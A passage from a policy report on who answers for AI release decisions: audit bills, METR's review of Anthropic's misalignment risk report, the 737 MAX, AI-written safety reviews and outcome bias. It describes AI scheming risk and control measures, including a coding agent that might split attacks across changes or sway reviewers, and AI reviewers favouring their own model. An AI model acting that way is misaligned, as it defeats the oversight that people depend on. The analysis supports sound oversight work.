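| Reported the weakness but recommended a fix that was too weak | Made the fix | No |
| Missed a weakness that a careful assessor would have found | Had no warning | No |
| Missed a weakness that nobody could have found | Had no warning | No |

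The rule comes close to strict liability for the assessor, because taking care is no defence and a regulator is most likely to examine a model's safeguards after a disaster, when the warning signs look obvious. But the rule doesn't depend on outcomes alone, since an assessor could lose its licence before any harm occurred, and could keep it after harm if the safeguards had been adequate.

Revoking assessors' licences for missing a fault gives them a strong reason to look for faults, even though being paid by the developer might discourage them. It also encourages them to report every fault they can think of. If an assessor sent the executive 200 recommendations and she spent ten hours on each, they would take 2,000 hours, twice the time she has for reviewing in a year. Requiring the assessor to rank its findings and explain which ones should delay a release would help. A better rule would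 also let an assessor keep its licence if it could show that a competent assessment would have missed the fault.

The threat to revoke a licence may be hard to carry out. If only two organisations were licensed and one lost its licence, all its clients would have to move to the other. A regulator might hesitate to cause that, much as FedRAMP hesitated to refuse a product that many agencies already used.

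The bill pairs this strict licensing rule with broad legal protection for assessors. Nobody could sue a licensed assessor over a catastrophe involving a model it had assessed, unless wilful misconduct by the assessor caused death or serious physical injury. If the worm did $2 billion of damage but hurt no one, the owners of the machines would have no claim against the assessor, even if it had lied. They could still sue the developer, because the protection doesn't cover the developer or its signer.

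The person who signs for the assessor may not have that protection either. A lead partner has to certify that each report is accurate and omits nothing material, but the immunity clause mentions only the organisation. Congress could easily extend the clause to the organisation's employees.

### The bill's status and the Illinois law

The bill had not become law by early December. In August, Kelley (2026) reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* that Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted a committee to work on the bill in September and to add rules on containing models. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the eleven AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor by 17 September.

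Lori Trahan, a Democrat who had cosponsored the bill, released a summary of a revised version on 19 November and promised the full text later, according to Targeted News Service. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) notes that Obernolte had not formally joined the new version by 4 December. The current Congress ends in early January, so a bill that hasn't passed by then will have to be reintroduced.

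The revision matters for Illinois, where SB 315 already requires annual outside audits. The July bill would have stopped states from imposing their own audit requirements on developers, and the sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary* lists SB 315 among the bill's targets. Hashim and colleagues report that the revised bill would leave stronger state laws in place.

The July bill's nearest equivalent to the Illinois audit is its yearly compliance audit. Both audits happen too rarely to guide most releases, so they can show whether a developer's process works but can't approve each result. The FRONTIER Act would add a report every six months, and an extra one within seven days if the assessor decided that an earlier favourable finding no longer held. The extra report is probably the most valuable part of the bill for a signer who relies on that finding.

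### What an outside auditor can confirm

SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have promised the White House that they will each hire an auditor by 31 December, without waiting for Congress (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). The pledge is voluntary and sets no date for finishing the work. The companies have until 31 January to put minimum internal standards for their safety controls in place, so an auditor could start a month before there are standards to check.

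A company can truthfully say it has been audited whether the auditor spent a day reading public documents or six months inside the company. To show how thorough an audit was, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four AI Assurance Levels. At level 1, which matches the best current practice, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can mainly comment on a particular system. Level 2 requires the auditor to see more confidential information, rely less on the company's statements and examine risks across the whole company. They recommend level 1 as a minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

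At level 4, an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues say that neither level 3 nor level 4 is feasible yet. An auditor hired now could therefore give the executive an independent opinion, but couldn't rule out that one of the executive's colleagues had hidden a bad test result from them both.

They also want each finding to list its assumptions and to lapse automatically when any of them stops being true. If an audit assumed the old filter, for instance, the executive could no longer cite the audit as an excuse after approving the looser one.

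To protect auditors' independence, the paper recommends disclosing financial ties, using standard contracts that stop companies from seeking out lenient auditors, and setting waiting periods for people who move between auditing and industry. It also calls for urgent work on ways to pay auditors without making them dependent on the companies they audit. Several of its authors work for organisations that assess AI, so they stand to gain if the market for assessments grows, but these proposals would also restrict their employers.

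The paper supports legal protection for good-faith auditing and safety research, provided auditors follow established best practices and the protection leaves no gap in liability. The FRONTIER Act's immunity is looser, because its main condition is that the assessor held a licence at the time.

METR's *Review of the “Misalignment in high-stakes settings” section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 20 October 2026, shows how much an outsider can establish today. Anthropic had concluded that, as of July, there was a low risk of its models causing catastrophic harm through misalignment (pursuing goals their developers didn't intend). METR's best guess was that this was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause such harm, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment"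 and doubted that the report's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

Confidential examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An outsider with such access can confirm whether a published report fairly represents the evidence behind it. No one can yet confirm that a model has no hidden goals, and even a level 4 audit would only rule out deception by the company, not by the model.

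Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer approve these reports. The review supports their conclusion but not their reasons, which will get weaker as the models improve. If they approve a much more capable model on the same evidence, they can't claim to have had no warning.

An assessor also depends on employees who are willing to talk. One of the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in October said the company had objected to how the researcher communicated with METR.

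### Evaluators and supervisors

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators permanent access to the company on the same terms as employees. OpenAI's Sam Altman made the same commitment. An evaluator with this access could read the objections to the looser filter before the executive signed, rather than learn about the worm a year later.

Amodei compared his plan to bank supervision. Rosenbacke and colleagues reply that bank supervisors have three things the plan leaves out: funding that the bank can't withdraw, a set of steps that escalate from a question to an order, and the power to act, for example by freezing a product. They propose a supervisor with all three. Developers would pay into a shared fund run by an independent body. A concern would go to a named senior person at the developer, then to the board and then to the independent body,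 with a deadline at each step.

The supervisor could stop a short, published list of actions: starting a training run above a set size, releasing a model above a set level of capability, or letting AI agents work outside a closed test environment. Loosening the filter might not be on the list, since it changes a model that the developer has already released. Whoever wrote the list would have to decide whether weakening a safeguard counts as a new release.

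| Assessor | Who pays | What it sees | What it can do if it disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly auditor in the FRONTIER Act | The developer, but the fee can't depend on the result | Everything reasonably necessary for the audit | Describe the problem in a report that the developer must publish with redactions |
| Independent verification organisation in the FRONTIER Act | Presumably the developer | Everything reasonably necessary for ongoing assessment | Tell the government, and refer imminent catastrophic risks within 72 hours |
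| Embedded evaluator promised in September | No independent funding promised | What an employee sees | Warn, but not stop a release |
| Supervisor proposed by Rosenbacke and colleagues | A fund shared by developers | What an employee sees | Stop certain actions |

A contract could create this power before any law did. Before the United States had a central bank, the New York clearing house, an association of banks, examined members when rumours spread and expelled those that failed. But Rosenbacke and colleagues admit that a developer could withdraw from a contract when a stop threatened years of work. They propose that the stops on training and releases take effect only once a set number of developers have signed, so that the first to join don't fall behind the rest.

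A supervisor might also be too cautious. In the earlier calculation, someone who gained nothing from a release and could suffer for approving it would refuse any risk. The proposal calls for a quick appeal, rules on how much evidence a stop requires, and a time limit on emergency stops that only the independent body could extend. A supervisor might also fail to use its powers. Swiss regulators had worried about Credit Suisse for years and used many of their powers, but never the strongest, before the bank collapsed in 2023. The supervisor would therefore also have to record its decisions not to act.

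Two of the bills before Congress would instead let the government block a release. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the Commerce Secretary block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The MONITOR Act would require approval before every release of an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues consider SAFE the strongest of the three bills but point out that most of it would not take effect for 18 months. A government evaluator doesn't depend on the developer for a salary, but mandatory approval could produce queues like those at England's building regulator.

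### Boeing employees and the 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, has long delegated some of that work to manufacturers' staff, because they know the aircraft and the agency could never hire enough engineers to check everything itself. Under an older system, the FAA appointed these delegates and they reported to the agency. Under a newer one, which Boeing joined in 2009, Boeing chose them and they reported to Boeing managers. By the time of the 737 MAX, about 1,500 Boeing employees worked in this system, and an FAA office of around 45 people oversaw them.

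The FAA initially kept control of 59 of the 87 certification plans for the MAX, according to the Transportation Department's inspector general. By November 2016, the FAA had delegated 79 of 91 plans to Boeing.

Boeing had added software called MCAS to make the new plane handle like older 737s. It relied on one sensor at a time and pushed the nose down when that sensor indicated that the nose was too high. In 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds and let it move the tail about four times as far. The FAA staff who decided what pilots needed to learn did not know about this change and agreed to leave MCAS out of the manual. On two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, a sensor gave a false reading, MCAS repeatedly forced the nose down, and the pilots could not recover.

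A House of Representatives committee found that the delegates had not given the FAA the information it needed. In a simulator test in 2012, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and described the result as catastrophic. At least four delegates knew about the test, but none of them told the FAA. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of the delegates who responded said they had perceived potential undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The delegates had formal authority to refuse, but their careers depended on Boeing.

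The FAA also made mistakes. Its managers sometimes sided with Boeing against the agency's engineers. After the first crash, an FAA analysis estimated that the MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime if Boeing did not fix MCAS. The agency let the plane keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, and the second crash came less than five months after the first.

Prosecutors charged only one individual, Mark Forkner, who had been the MAX's chief technical pilot, with deceiving the FAA about MCAS. His lawyers said that Boeing's engineers had not told him about the change to MCAS and that he was a scapegoat. A jury acquitted him in March 2022 after deliberating for less than two hours. He wasn't one of the FAA's delegates, and he hadn't designed MCAS or approved the aircraft.

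Boeing avoided a trial in 2021 by agreeing to pay more than $2.5 billion, of which $243.6 million was a criminal penalty. Most of the rest compensated airlines. In 2024 prosecutors said Boeing had broken the agreement, but a judge rejected the guilty plea that followed. Boeing and the prosecutors then reached another deal, and the judge dismissed the case in November 2025. Dennis Muilenburg, the chief executive during both crashes, left Boeing with shares and pension benefits worth about $62 million. He later paid $1 million to settle a civil claim that he had misled investors about the plane's safety.

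Although 1,500 delegates and a chain of executives and officials were involved, only one individual was criminally tried, and no one was convicted. Naming more people would not have fixed this by itself, because each person had only part of the information. Signers need someone to tell them when an approved system changes. The delegates' judgments about the early MCAS were of little use once Boeing made it stronger.

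Congress changed the system in December 2020. The FAA must now approve each delegate individually and assign advisers whom delegates can consult. Company supervisors who interfere with a delegate's work can be fined personally. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information, and the FAA can't delegate findings on critical design features until it has checked assumptions about how pilots will react. That last rule addresses the MCAS failure, since Boeing had assumed pilots would respond within about four seconds.

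An AI regulator would have trouble copying the whole reform. The FAA can define critical features because it has decades of accident reports and detailed standards for flight controls, and AI has neither. But the AI regulator could choose its own delegates at a developer and keep some decisions for itself, such as whether to weaken a safeguard against cyberattacks.

Even under the reformed system, delegates remain on the company's payroll. An expert panel reported in February 2024 that Boeing's reorganisation had reduced but not eliminated the opportunities for retaliation against them, because managers could still influence their salaries and the order in which they would be laid off.

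## Assessments written or checked by AI

The executive at the fictional developer would be 2,240 hours short each year if she reviewed every change herself. An AI model can read a safety case in minutes, so automation could save her more time than tiering or delegation.

A signed safety case is weaker evidence of human understanding when AI can write it. Writing a good one used to require people who understood the system, so the document showed that such people existed. A language model can now write a fluent safety case and a second model can review it, so an executive could sign an argument that no person has understood.

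### What AI already does in safety assessments

One Anthropic system card includes an automated audit of the model's behaviour, automated monitoring of how staff use it, and a section in which Claude reviews the company's assessment of Claude. A reader can see where Claude reviewed the text, but not necessarily where it helped write it.

Claude also reviewed part of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report before publication. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), Anthropic gave Claude Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked whether the draft misrepresented or left out anything the company knew. The review took 24 minutes, compared with the 40 hours the executive allows for a major release.

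Claude pointed out its own conflict of interest and called the draft largely faithful, but criticised one section as "more reassuring than the full record supports". It also wrote that a mechanism for keeping test material out of training data had failed repeatedly, and that the company had redacted an informative incident it could have described in outline. A fast review doesn't help much if staff lack the time to respond to it. Anthropic called the criticisms fair and said that, given more time, the first two would have been worth addressing in more detail, but it published the report anyway, with the criticisms included.

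The 2025 pilot version of this report had a slower review. An internal stress-testing team and METR both saw unpublished evidence and wrote their own opinions, and Anthropic revised the text several times in response.

Anthropic has also used AI to search more records than people could have read. For eleven months, its filters against biological weapons didn't run on the platforms where about 50,000 people, mostly working for outside vendors, gave feedback on its models. Claude Sonnet 5 screened everything these people had written, across around 133 million exchanges, and flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. All but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate red-teaming. Staff read those 62 and a random 30 of the red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

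This was probably the only practical way to do the search. But reading flagged transcripts can't show what Sonnet 5 missed. To estimate how much it missed, someone would have to hide known examples of misuse among the transcripts and count how many the model found.

Researchers are trying to automate the review of safety cases too. *LLMs as Judges* (2025) notes that safety cases can be several hundred pages long and that people still do most of the reviewing. The researchers turned review criteria into formal rules and had language models apply them. They consider it crucial to keep a human in the loop, though this only helps if the human understands what the model has reviewed.

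### Making a signer's understanding visible

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, propose a way to check this. They list four "objects of understanding" that a decision-maker has to grasp. The executive's questions about the looser filter might be:

| Object of understanding | What she has to grasp about the looser filter |
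|---|---|
| Safety justification | Why the test results show that the filter still stops enough worm requests |
| System in context | Who can use the model, what tools it has and what else could stop an attack |
| Decision in frame | What customers gain, and what happens if she is wrong |
| Frame selection | Why she is choosing between two filters instead of, say, giving vetted customers separate access |

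Someone could answer the first three questions perfectly and still be deciding the wrong thing, so the researchers treat frame selection as a condition for the rest.

The experts who know the system write an Understanding Basis, which explains why the available understanding is good enough for this decision. They build it with Assurance 2.0, a method for constructing and attacking safety cases, and they check four things:

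- **Internal coherence:** the argument holds together when people try to break it.
- **Tethering:** each part of the argument rests on evidence.
- **Felicitous falsehoods:** the simplifications are untrue but close enough for the decision, such as treating a fixed set of worm requests as typical of what criminals will ask.
- **External coherence:** the argument agrees with what other fields know, or explains why it differs.

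Tethering claims to their evidence can show when a confident sentence has little support. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that Anthropic's conclusion about automated research in its February 2026 risk report rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees, because the model had become too capable for most of the tests. A signer could reasonably accept such a survey, but she should know that the conclusion depends on it.

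The experts also look for "pathological coherence", where an argument is neat only because someone has left out awkward facts or smoothed over a disagreement. This check seems especially important for text from a language model, which can make weak and strong arguments sound equally good.

The decision-maker then writes a Personal Understanding Statement. In it she claims to understand enough to make the decision, and backs this up by showing that she can explain, reason, predict, challenge and revise. Instead of mastering every detail, she can use "warranted deference" for some parts, explaining what each part does in the argument and why she trusts the people who understand it.

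The statement includes a list of what she doesn't understand. For each item, she records how well she understands it, from "not at all" to "fully", and whether her decision depends on it. She can leave a gap if her decision doesn't depend on it. Otherwise, she has to learn more, justify relying on someone else or decline to decide.

A lawyer could quote the register against her, as with other written doubts. A regulator that wants honest entries would therefore have to treat a well-kept register as evidence of care.

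### One claim from the robotics trial

The researchers tried the method on RobotCorp, a fictional company whose robots work alongside people. RobotCorp wants an AI coding agent based on Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 to write software for its products. They had to consider whether the agent might scheme, or secretly pursue aims the company doesn't share.

Google DeepMind had already published a safety case on scheming for this model. It assumed that oversight that works on human employees would work equally well on an AI. RobotCorp's team first adopted this assumption and then found several problems with it. An agent may write more code than reviewers can read, split an attack across several changes, or sway reviewers with its own description of the code. RobotCorp would also be buying the model without the oversight it has at Google. The assumption contained no number, so no measurement could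 have shown it to be wrong.

The team withdrew the claim but kept it on file. The replacement was that RobotCorp's checks would catch at least a stated share of planted attacks, without too many false alarms, even if the attacker coded as well as the company's best reviewer. Five controls support it:

- The system blocks code that doesn't match an approved request.
- Several different automated tools check the code where the agent can't alter them.
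- Another check examines all the agent's changes together.
- Two people review safety-relevant code before seeing the agent's explanation of it.
- If the company confirms scheming, it suspends the agent and quarantines its code.

The new claim is better because someone could test it. Nobody has tested it, since RobotCorp doesn't exist, and the team never set what share of attacks the controls must catch.

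The researchers also devised tests of whether a decision-maker understands the case. These are five of them:

| Capability | Test | How she passes |
|---|---|---|
| Explain | Describe the oversight argument, unaided, to someone who doesn't know it | The listener can repeat it afterwards |
| Reason | Reconstruct why the team withdrew the first claim | Her account matches the logic of the safety case |
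| Predict | Say what follows if the controls prove unreliable | She records her prediction before seeing the answer |
| Challenge | Look for an error that an expert has planted in the safety case | She finds it |
| Revise | State what evidence would change her recommendation | Her conditions are measurable and concern an important claim |

One team member played the decision-maker for the safety justification. The decision depended on the controls' claimed performance, for which the register entry was "its role only". Under the method's rules, the decision-maker couldn't go ahead without better evidence or a good reason to defer to someone else.

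A colleague covered the decision under consideration and kept a separate register. One entry concerned the safety case's top-level target, a chance of unacceptable harm below 1 in 10,000 over three months. The colleague understood where that number came from "not at all", and the safety case did not derive it. Many readers would not have questioned such a precise figure in a well-written document.

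The exercise changed the team's decision from whether to deploy the agent to whether to keep paying for controls and evidence. The team also compared the safety case with British guidance on human insiders and noticed that the case left out the risk that the AI might influence employees.

A team of four, with a research lead and the method's developer, did this work in 12 weeks. Barrett and colleagues showed that people can produce these documents and that doing so uncovers gaps, even for those who built the case. But nobody took the tests, so it is unknown whether the tests can distinguish a signer who understands a system from one who has rehearsed the answers. Each team member also covered only one of the four objects, while a real signer would need all four. Some tests let the decision-maker mark her own work.

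If the tests took the executive eight hours per decision, they would add 48 hours a year for her six major releases and 2,400 hours for the 300 smaller changes. She could use the tests for the releases and perhaps for decisions about the limits within which engineers make changes without asking her.

### Estimating confidence in a safety case

A signer may also want to know how likely the argument is to be right. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) applied Assurance 2.0 to part of a safety case about cyber misuse. The claim was that a developer could detect a new kind of AI-enabled attack and take its model offline within seven days. Monitoring would have to detect the attack within one day, staff would then have five days to update the safety case, and the company would have one more day to shut the model down.

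Each of these three claims rests on evidence and on an assumption about that evidence, and a further assumption links the claims. If these seven elements are independent, confidence in the overall claim is the product of their probabilities, which is about 17% with illustrative values between 60% and 90%.

A more cautious method adds up the doubts and subtracts the total from 100%, which gives a lower bound even if the parts aren't independent. In this example the doubts add up to 150%, so the lower bound is zero.

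For 95% confidence in the overall claim, each of the seven parts would need about 99.3%. A complete safety case has many more parts, and with 100 parts at 99.3% each, the product would be only about 50%. The calculation also gives more thorough cases a lower result, because every extra claim adds some doubt. Separate arguments for the same conclusion can raise confidence, but if the same model wrote them, they may share a mistake.

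The calculation is more useful for finding the weakest part. In the example, settling a doubt about detecting attacks raises confidence from 17% to 25%, while settling one about whether executives would shut the model down raises it only to 20%. Assurance 2.0's creators put little weight on the absolute figures. In a study of 19 safety practitioners that the paper cites, 13 viewed such numbers negatively and only one viewed them positively.

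The researchers also tried using AI to estimate the probabilities. They had 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini play experts such as economists and policy analysts, make estimates and revise them in up to five rounds. On 100 forecasting questions, the panel was better calibrated than the forecasting site Metaculus. The panel then estimated a 67% chance that developers lack the incentive to shut a model down. Repeated runs gave similar answers, but the 50 copies could all be wrong for the same reason because they are the same model.

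For executives, Barrett and colleagues recommend a simple picture showing the quality of the evidence, the quality of the argument, how far experts agree and a numerical confidence level. They recommend describing a risk as a 10% chance of harm rather than a 90% chance of safety, because the positive wording encourages people to take risks. They also suggest a written "sentencing statement", in which a reviewer explains why the judgement is sound, which doubts she explored and what evidence would prove her wrong. The executive could write one herself, and a board would probably learn more from it than from a percentage.

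### Time to build and time to check

Rosenbacke and colleagues want developers to publish two figures for each new generation of models. Time to build runs from the start of training until the model is ready for release. Time to check is how long an independent team with full access takes to complete a predefined review. The review has to establish what the model can now do, what people can no longer trust it to do and what remains unexplained. The second figure measures the time to check a model rather than the time to understand it, because understanding may never be complete.

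The two numbers are meant to reveal "review debt", which builds up when a developer trains or releases a new model before anyone has properly assessed important questions about the last one. Neither number has a correct value, and a review doesn't have to be shorter than the training. Suppose each major release at the fictional developer raises ten such questions, and staff settle seven before the next release. After six releases, 18 questions are still open, and the executive is approving new models without having resolved them.

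Rosenbacke and colleagues caution that neither figure shows whether a model is safe, since the speed of a review doesn't determine its quality. AI reviewers make the figures even harder to interpret. If an AI finished its review in 24 minutes, checking would look almost instant, although people might need weeks to deal with what it found. Developers should therefore report separately how long people spent on the review and how many questions remain open.

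### How people handle automated advice

Published studies don't yet seem to cover executives who approve AI-written safety cases. The closest recent evidence is a 2025 medical trial in Pakistan, in which Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors advice from ChatGPT on six written cases. All the doctors had completed 20 hours of AI training, which included how to evaluate AI answers critically. For half of them, the advice on three cases contained deliberate errors. These doctors scored 73% on average, while those who received correct advice scored 85%.

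Training didn't fully protect the doctors, even though they knew AI makes mistakes. But no group worked without AI, so the trial can't show whether they would have done better alone.

Experience seems to help people catch an AI's mistakes. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) showed 27 radiologists mammograms with ratings that supposedly came from an AI. The most experienced were right about 82% of the time when the suggested rating was correct and 45% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, accuracy fell from 80% to 20%. This supports choosing a signer who could do the review herself, although even the most experienced radiologists did much worse when the suggested rating was wrong.

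An assessor's skill may fade if she stops using it. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help doctors find growths during colonoscopies. When the doctors worked without it, they found at least one precancerous growth in 22% of patients, down from 28% before the clinics had AI. Other changes at the clinics could explain part of the fall.

Reliable systems also make people stop paying attention. Htin's *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* gives the example of the 2021 Sriwijaya Air crash, in which the pilots failed to monitor their engine instruments for several minutes while the automatic throttle malfunctioned. An executive reviewing one major release has far more time than a pilot, so the comparison fits better when she approves dozens of routine changes in a row and the AI has been right about all of them.

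Htin recommends adding "friction", for example by making a judge write down her reasoning before she sees an algorithm's risk score. The executive could record her own view of a change before reading the AI's verdict. RobotCorp's two reviewers work on the same principle. Htin also recommends training people on cases where the AI fails, so they learn to recognize its mistakes.

### Whether relying on an AI reviewer is reasonable care

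Courts don't appear to have decided whether an executive who relied on an AI review before signing a safety case took reasonable care. Htin argues that following a widely recognised standard should count as initial evidence of care. No such standard exists for AI reviews of safety cases, so that rule wouldn't protect the executive yet.

The Hand formula, a traditional test in American negligence law, compares the cost of a precaution with the expected harm it would prevent. Suppose a review by human experts costs $200,000 and a failed major release could cause $20 billion of harm. The review is worth its cost if it lowers the chance of that harm by at least 0.001 percentage points, so replacing the experts with an AI to save money would be hard to defend. For a smaller change that could do at most $1 million of harm, a $2,000 human review would have to lower the risk by at least 0.2 percentage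 points to be worth its cost, so an AI review might well be enough.

Delaware law protects company directors who rely in good faith on an expert, provided they reasonably believe the matter is within the expert's competence and the company chose the expert carefully. This protection probably does not cover reliance on software, but anyone who signs an assessment should be able to say that an AI reviewer meets the same conditions. British financial regulators applied a similar standard, the reasonable-steps test, when they fined TSB's former chief information officer, who had accepted a supplier's assurances without enough evidence.

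An AI reviewer's objections can be useful to the executive even if the reviewer is often wrong, because a person can check them, as Anthropic did with Claude's three criticisms. An approval gives her nothing specific to check, so to rely on one she needs to know how often the reviewer misses a serious problem.

A person accountable for a safety assessment that relies on an AI reviewer needs to know what share of dangerous changes the reviewer misses and what share of safe ones it wrongly flags. Overall accuracy is not enough, because if 2% of changes are dangerous, a reviewer that approves everything is right 98% of the time but misses every dangerous one.

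She also needs to know whether the reviewer makes the same mistakes as the model that wrote the assessment. If each misses 10% of dangers, 1% get past both when their misses are independent, but 10% do when they miss the same ones. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* raises this concern about Anthropic's evaluations, because most of the AI evaluators came from the same family as the model they were judging.

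Favouritism is a separate problem that seems to be shrinking. *Section 4b*, a summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes tests of whether Claude models scored a transcript higher when told that Claude had written it. The older Haiku 4.5 measurably did, but for Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 the difference was less than 0.2 points out of 10. Even without favouritism, a reviewer can have the same blind spots as the writer.

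The fictional developer could measure the miss rate by planting flaws in safety cases. If the AI reviewer caught all 30 planted flaws, the executive could be 95% confident that it misses fewer than about 10% of flaws like those. It would have to catch about 300 in a row for the executive to be equally confident that it misses fewer than 1%. Real flaws may be harder to find, because people can plant only the kinds they have thought of. The developer would also have to repeat the test whenever it changed the reviewing model.

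## Reviewing a decision after harm

After the worm attack, a regulator has to work out whether the executive at the fictional developer made a bad decision or had bad luck. Rosenbacke and colleagues want a public review after a serious accident, or when there are credible signs that a company's process failed. The review would judge the decision rather than its result. Otherwise, they warn, signers will behave like a surgeon who protects his record by turning away the sickest patients.

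### Five questions about the looser filter

Reviewers should take the questions below in order, because each answer limits the next. For example, they can't fault the executive for leaving an objection unanswered if nobody had told her about it.

| Question | Finding that counts against the executive | Finding that points elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| What did people know? | She had read that the filter missed worm requests phrased in new ways | Engineers knew this, but the news had not reached her |
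| What did they disclose? | She left failed tests out of her report to the board | An engineer hid the failed tests from her despite her checks |
| Who objected? | She kept the security researcher out of the discussion | She asked the researcher, who raised no concerns |
| How did she answer? | She wrote only that the launch date was fixed | She had the objection tested and recorded why the remaining risk seemed acceptable |
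| Could she have refused? | She had the power to refuse and enough time to use it | The chief executive had overruled her earlier refusals |

To answer the first question, reviewers need dates. In the 2026 incident at OpenAI, staff saw signs of a problem in May but didn't grasp their significance until July. In hindsight, the signs from May look like a clear warning. Reviewers of a decision made in June would have to establish separately who had seen the signs, whether anyone had understood them and whether the signer had heard about them. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest recording the time between a warning sign and an adequate assessment. If a company usually took three days, a gap of two months would suggest a serious failure, though not necessarily by the signer.

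A good answer to an objection can still turn out to be wrong. If the executive had the researcher's concern tested and set a condition for restoring the old filter, she took it seriously, even though a criminal later proved the researcher right. Rosenbacke and colleagues would not defend anyone who ignored a warning without a written reason. But a written reason can be empty, so reviewers have to check whether it addressed the objection. They should also find out what happened to the researcher afterwards.

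### How the result distorts the judgment

People find it hard to judge a decision without letting the result influence them. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, gave 20 students 15 descriptions of medical decisions and asked them to rate the thinking behind each one, from −3 for inexcusable to 3 for clearly correct. In one case, a doctor goes ahead with a heart bypass that would relieve a man's pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but that kills 8% of patients. The students rated this decision 0.85 on average when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died, although they had the same information as the doctor. Across seven such pairs, the average gap was 0.70. Each student saw both versions, and many remembered and repeated their first rating, so the study probably understated the bias.

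*Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the bypass case online with 692 people, each of whom saw only one result. Participants rated the doctor's decision 1.81 on average after a success and 0.45 after a failure. Most thought they should take the result into account, but the 44 who thought they shouldn't also rated the decision higher after a success (1.71 on average) than after a failure (0.96). Telling reviewers to ignore the result is therefore unlikely to be enough.

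Professional experience doesn't remove the bias either. Strohmaier, Pluut and colleagues (2020) recruited 1,729 insolvency lawyers, accountants, judges and other specialists for *Hindsight bias and outcome bias in judging directors' liability*. Most of them investigate or decide on liability in their work. The participants read about a new chief executive with a risky plan to rescue a company. In the first of two studies, those who learned that the company had gone bankrupt rated the plan 6.19 on an 11-point scale, where higher is worse, compared with 4.83 among those who didn't know the result.

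In the first study, but not the second, the specialists who knew about the bankruptcy also considered the chief executive more legally responsible than the comparison group did. The comparison group in the second study had to imagine the bankruptcy before answering, which may have hidden a difference. Even so, a reviewer who thinks badly of a decision may not always find the person who made it liable.

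Hindsight bias is the related tendency to see a past event as more predictable than it was. It matters for signers because a negligence standard depends on what they could have foreseen. In the second study, specialists who knew about the bankruptcy put its earlier likelihood at 42%, compared with 34% among those who didn't. Kamin and Rachlinski (1995) found a similar effect with flood precautions, which mock jurors considered adequate until they learned a flood had happened. *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight* reports the bias among professional judges in a criminal case.

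### Making the review fairer

*Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias*, by Kneer and Skoczeń, reports ten experiments with 2,043 participants. In one scenario, a farm owner spends her budget on new kitchens for her workers' houses instead of flood barriers. Either nothing happens, or a flood kills a worker and two children. Participants who read about the deaths considered the flood more likely and the owner more negligent than those who read that nothing happened.

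Asking participants to estimate the risk before they learned the result helped only a little. Showing them both possible endings and then telling them which one had happened worked better. When an expert witness told them that the chance of a flood had been 5%, the difference in negligence judgments was no longer statistically significant. Participants still blamed the owner more after a flood and wanted to punish her more, but these gaps were about half as large as before.

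For AI releases, this supports putting a risk estimate in the decision record before anyone knows the result. Someone other than the signer should make the estimate, because a signer who expects a review has a reason to understate the risk. The estimate will probably help less than it did in the experiment, because experts can use decades of river data to estimate the chance of a flood but have nothing comparable for a new model.

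The results also support having one panel decide whether the signer was at fault and another decide on the sanction, so that the wish to punish has less influence on the finding. The first panel could read the signer's file alongside files from several uneventful releases, with the outcomes removed from all of them. This would work for an obscure failure but not for a famous disaster, which the panel would recognise.

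However, removing the outcome from the file isn't always right. Wittlin argues in *Hindsight Evidence* that a bad outcome can be evidence of a bad decision. Baron and Hershey also consider this inference reasonable when the reviewer doesn't know what the decision-maker knew. Nobes and colleagues (2023) found that people blame someone more after a bad accident mainly because they consider that person more negligent. That judgment could be a bias or a sensible inference.

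How strongly a disaster suggests carelessness depends on how common carelessness is. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 releases are careless and have a 2% chance of disaster, while the other 900 have a 0.5% chance. On average, two careless releases and 4.5 careful ones will end in disaster. A disaster raises the chance that a release was careless from 10% to 31%. That justifies a review, but the executive was still probably careful. If reviewers have a full record of what she knew and did, the disaster itself should add very little to their judgment. If she kept no record, they have more reason to count the disaster against her.

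Reviewing releases only after disasters would also miss 98 of the 100 careless ones. Reviewing 50 uneventful releases at random would find about five careless ones, with no disaster to distract the reviewers.

### Protected reports in aviation

In December 1974, an airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had misunderstood the same kind of instruction and narrowly missed the same mountain, but the warning had not reached the rest of the industry. The US Aviation Safety Reporting System began in 1976 to spread such warnings. Pilots, controllers, flight attendants, mechanics and others send reports to NASA, which has no power to punish them and removes their names before sharing what it learns.

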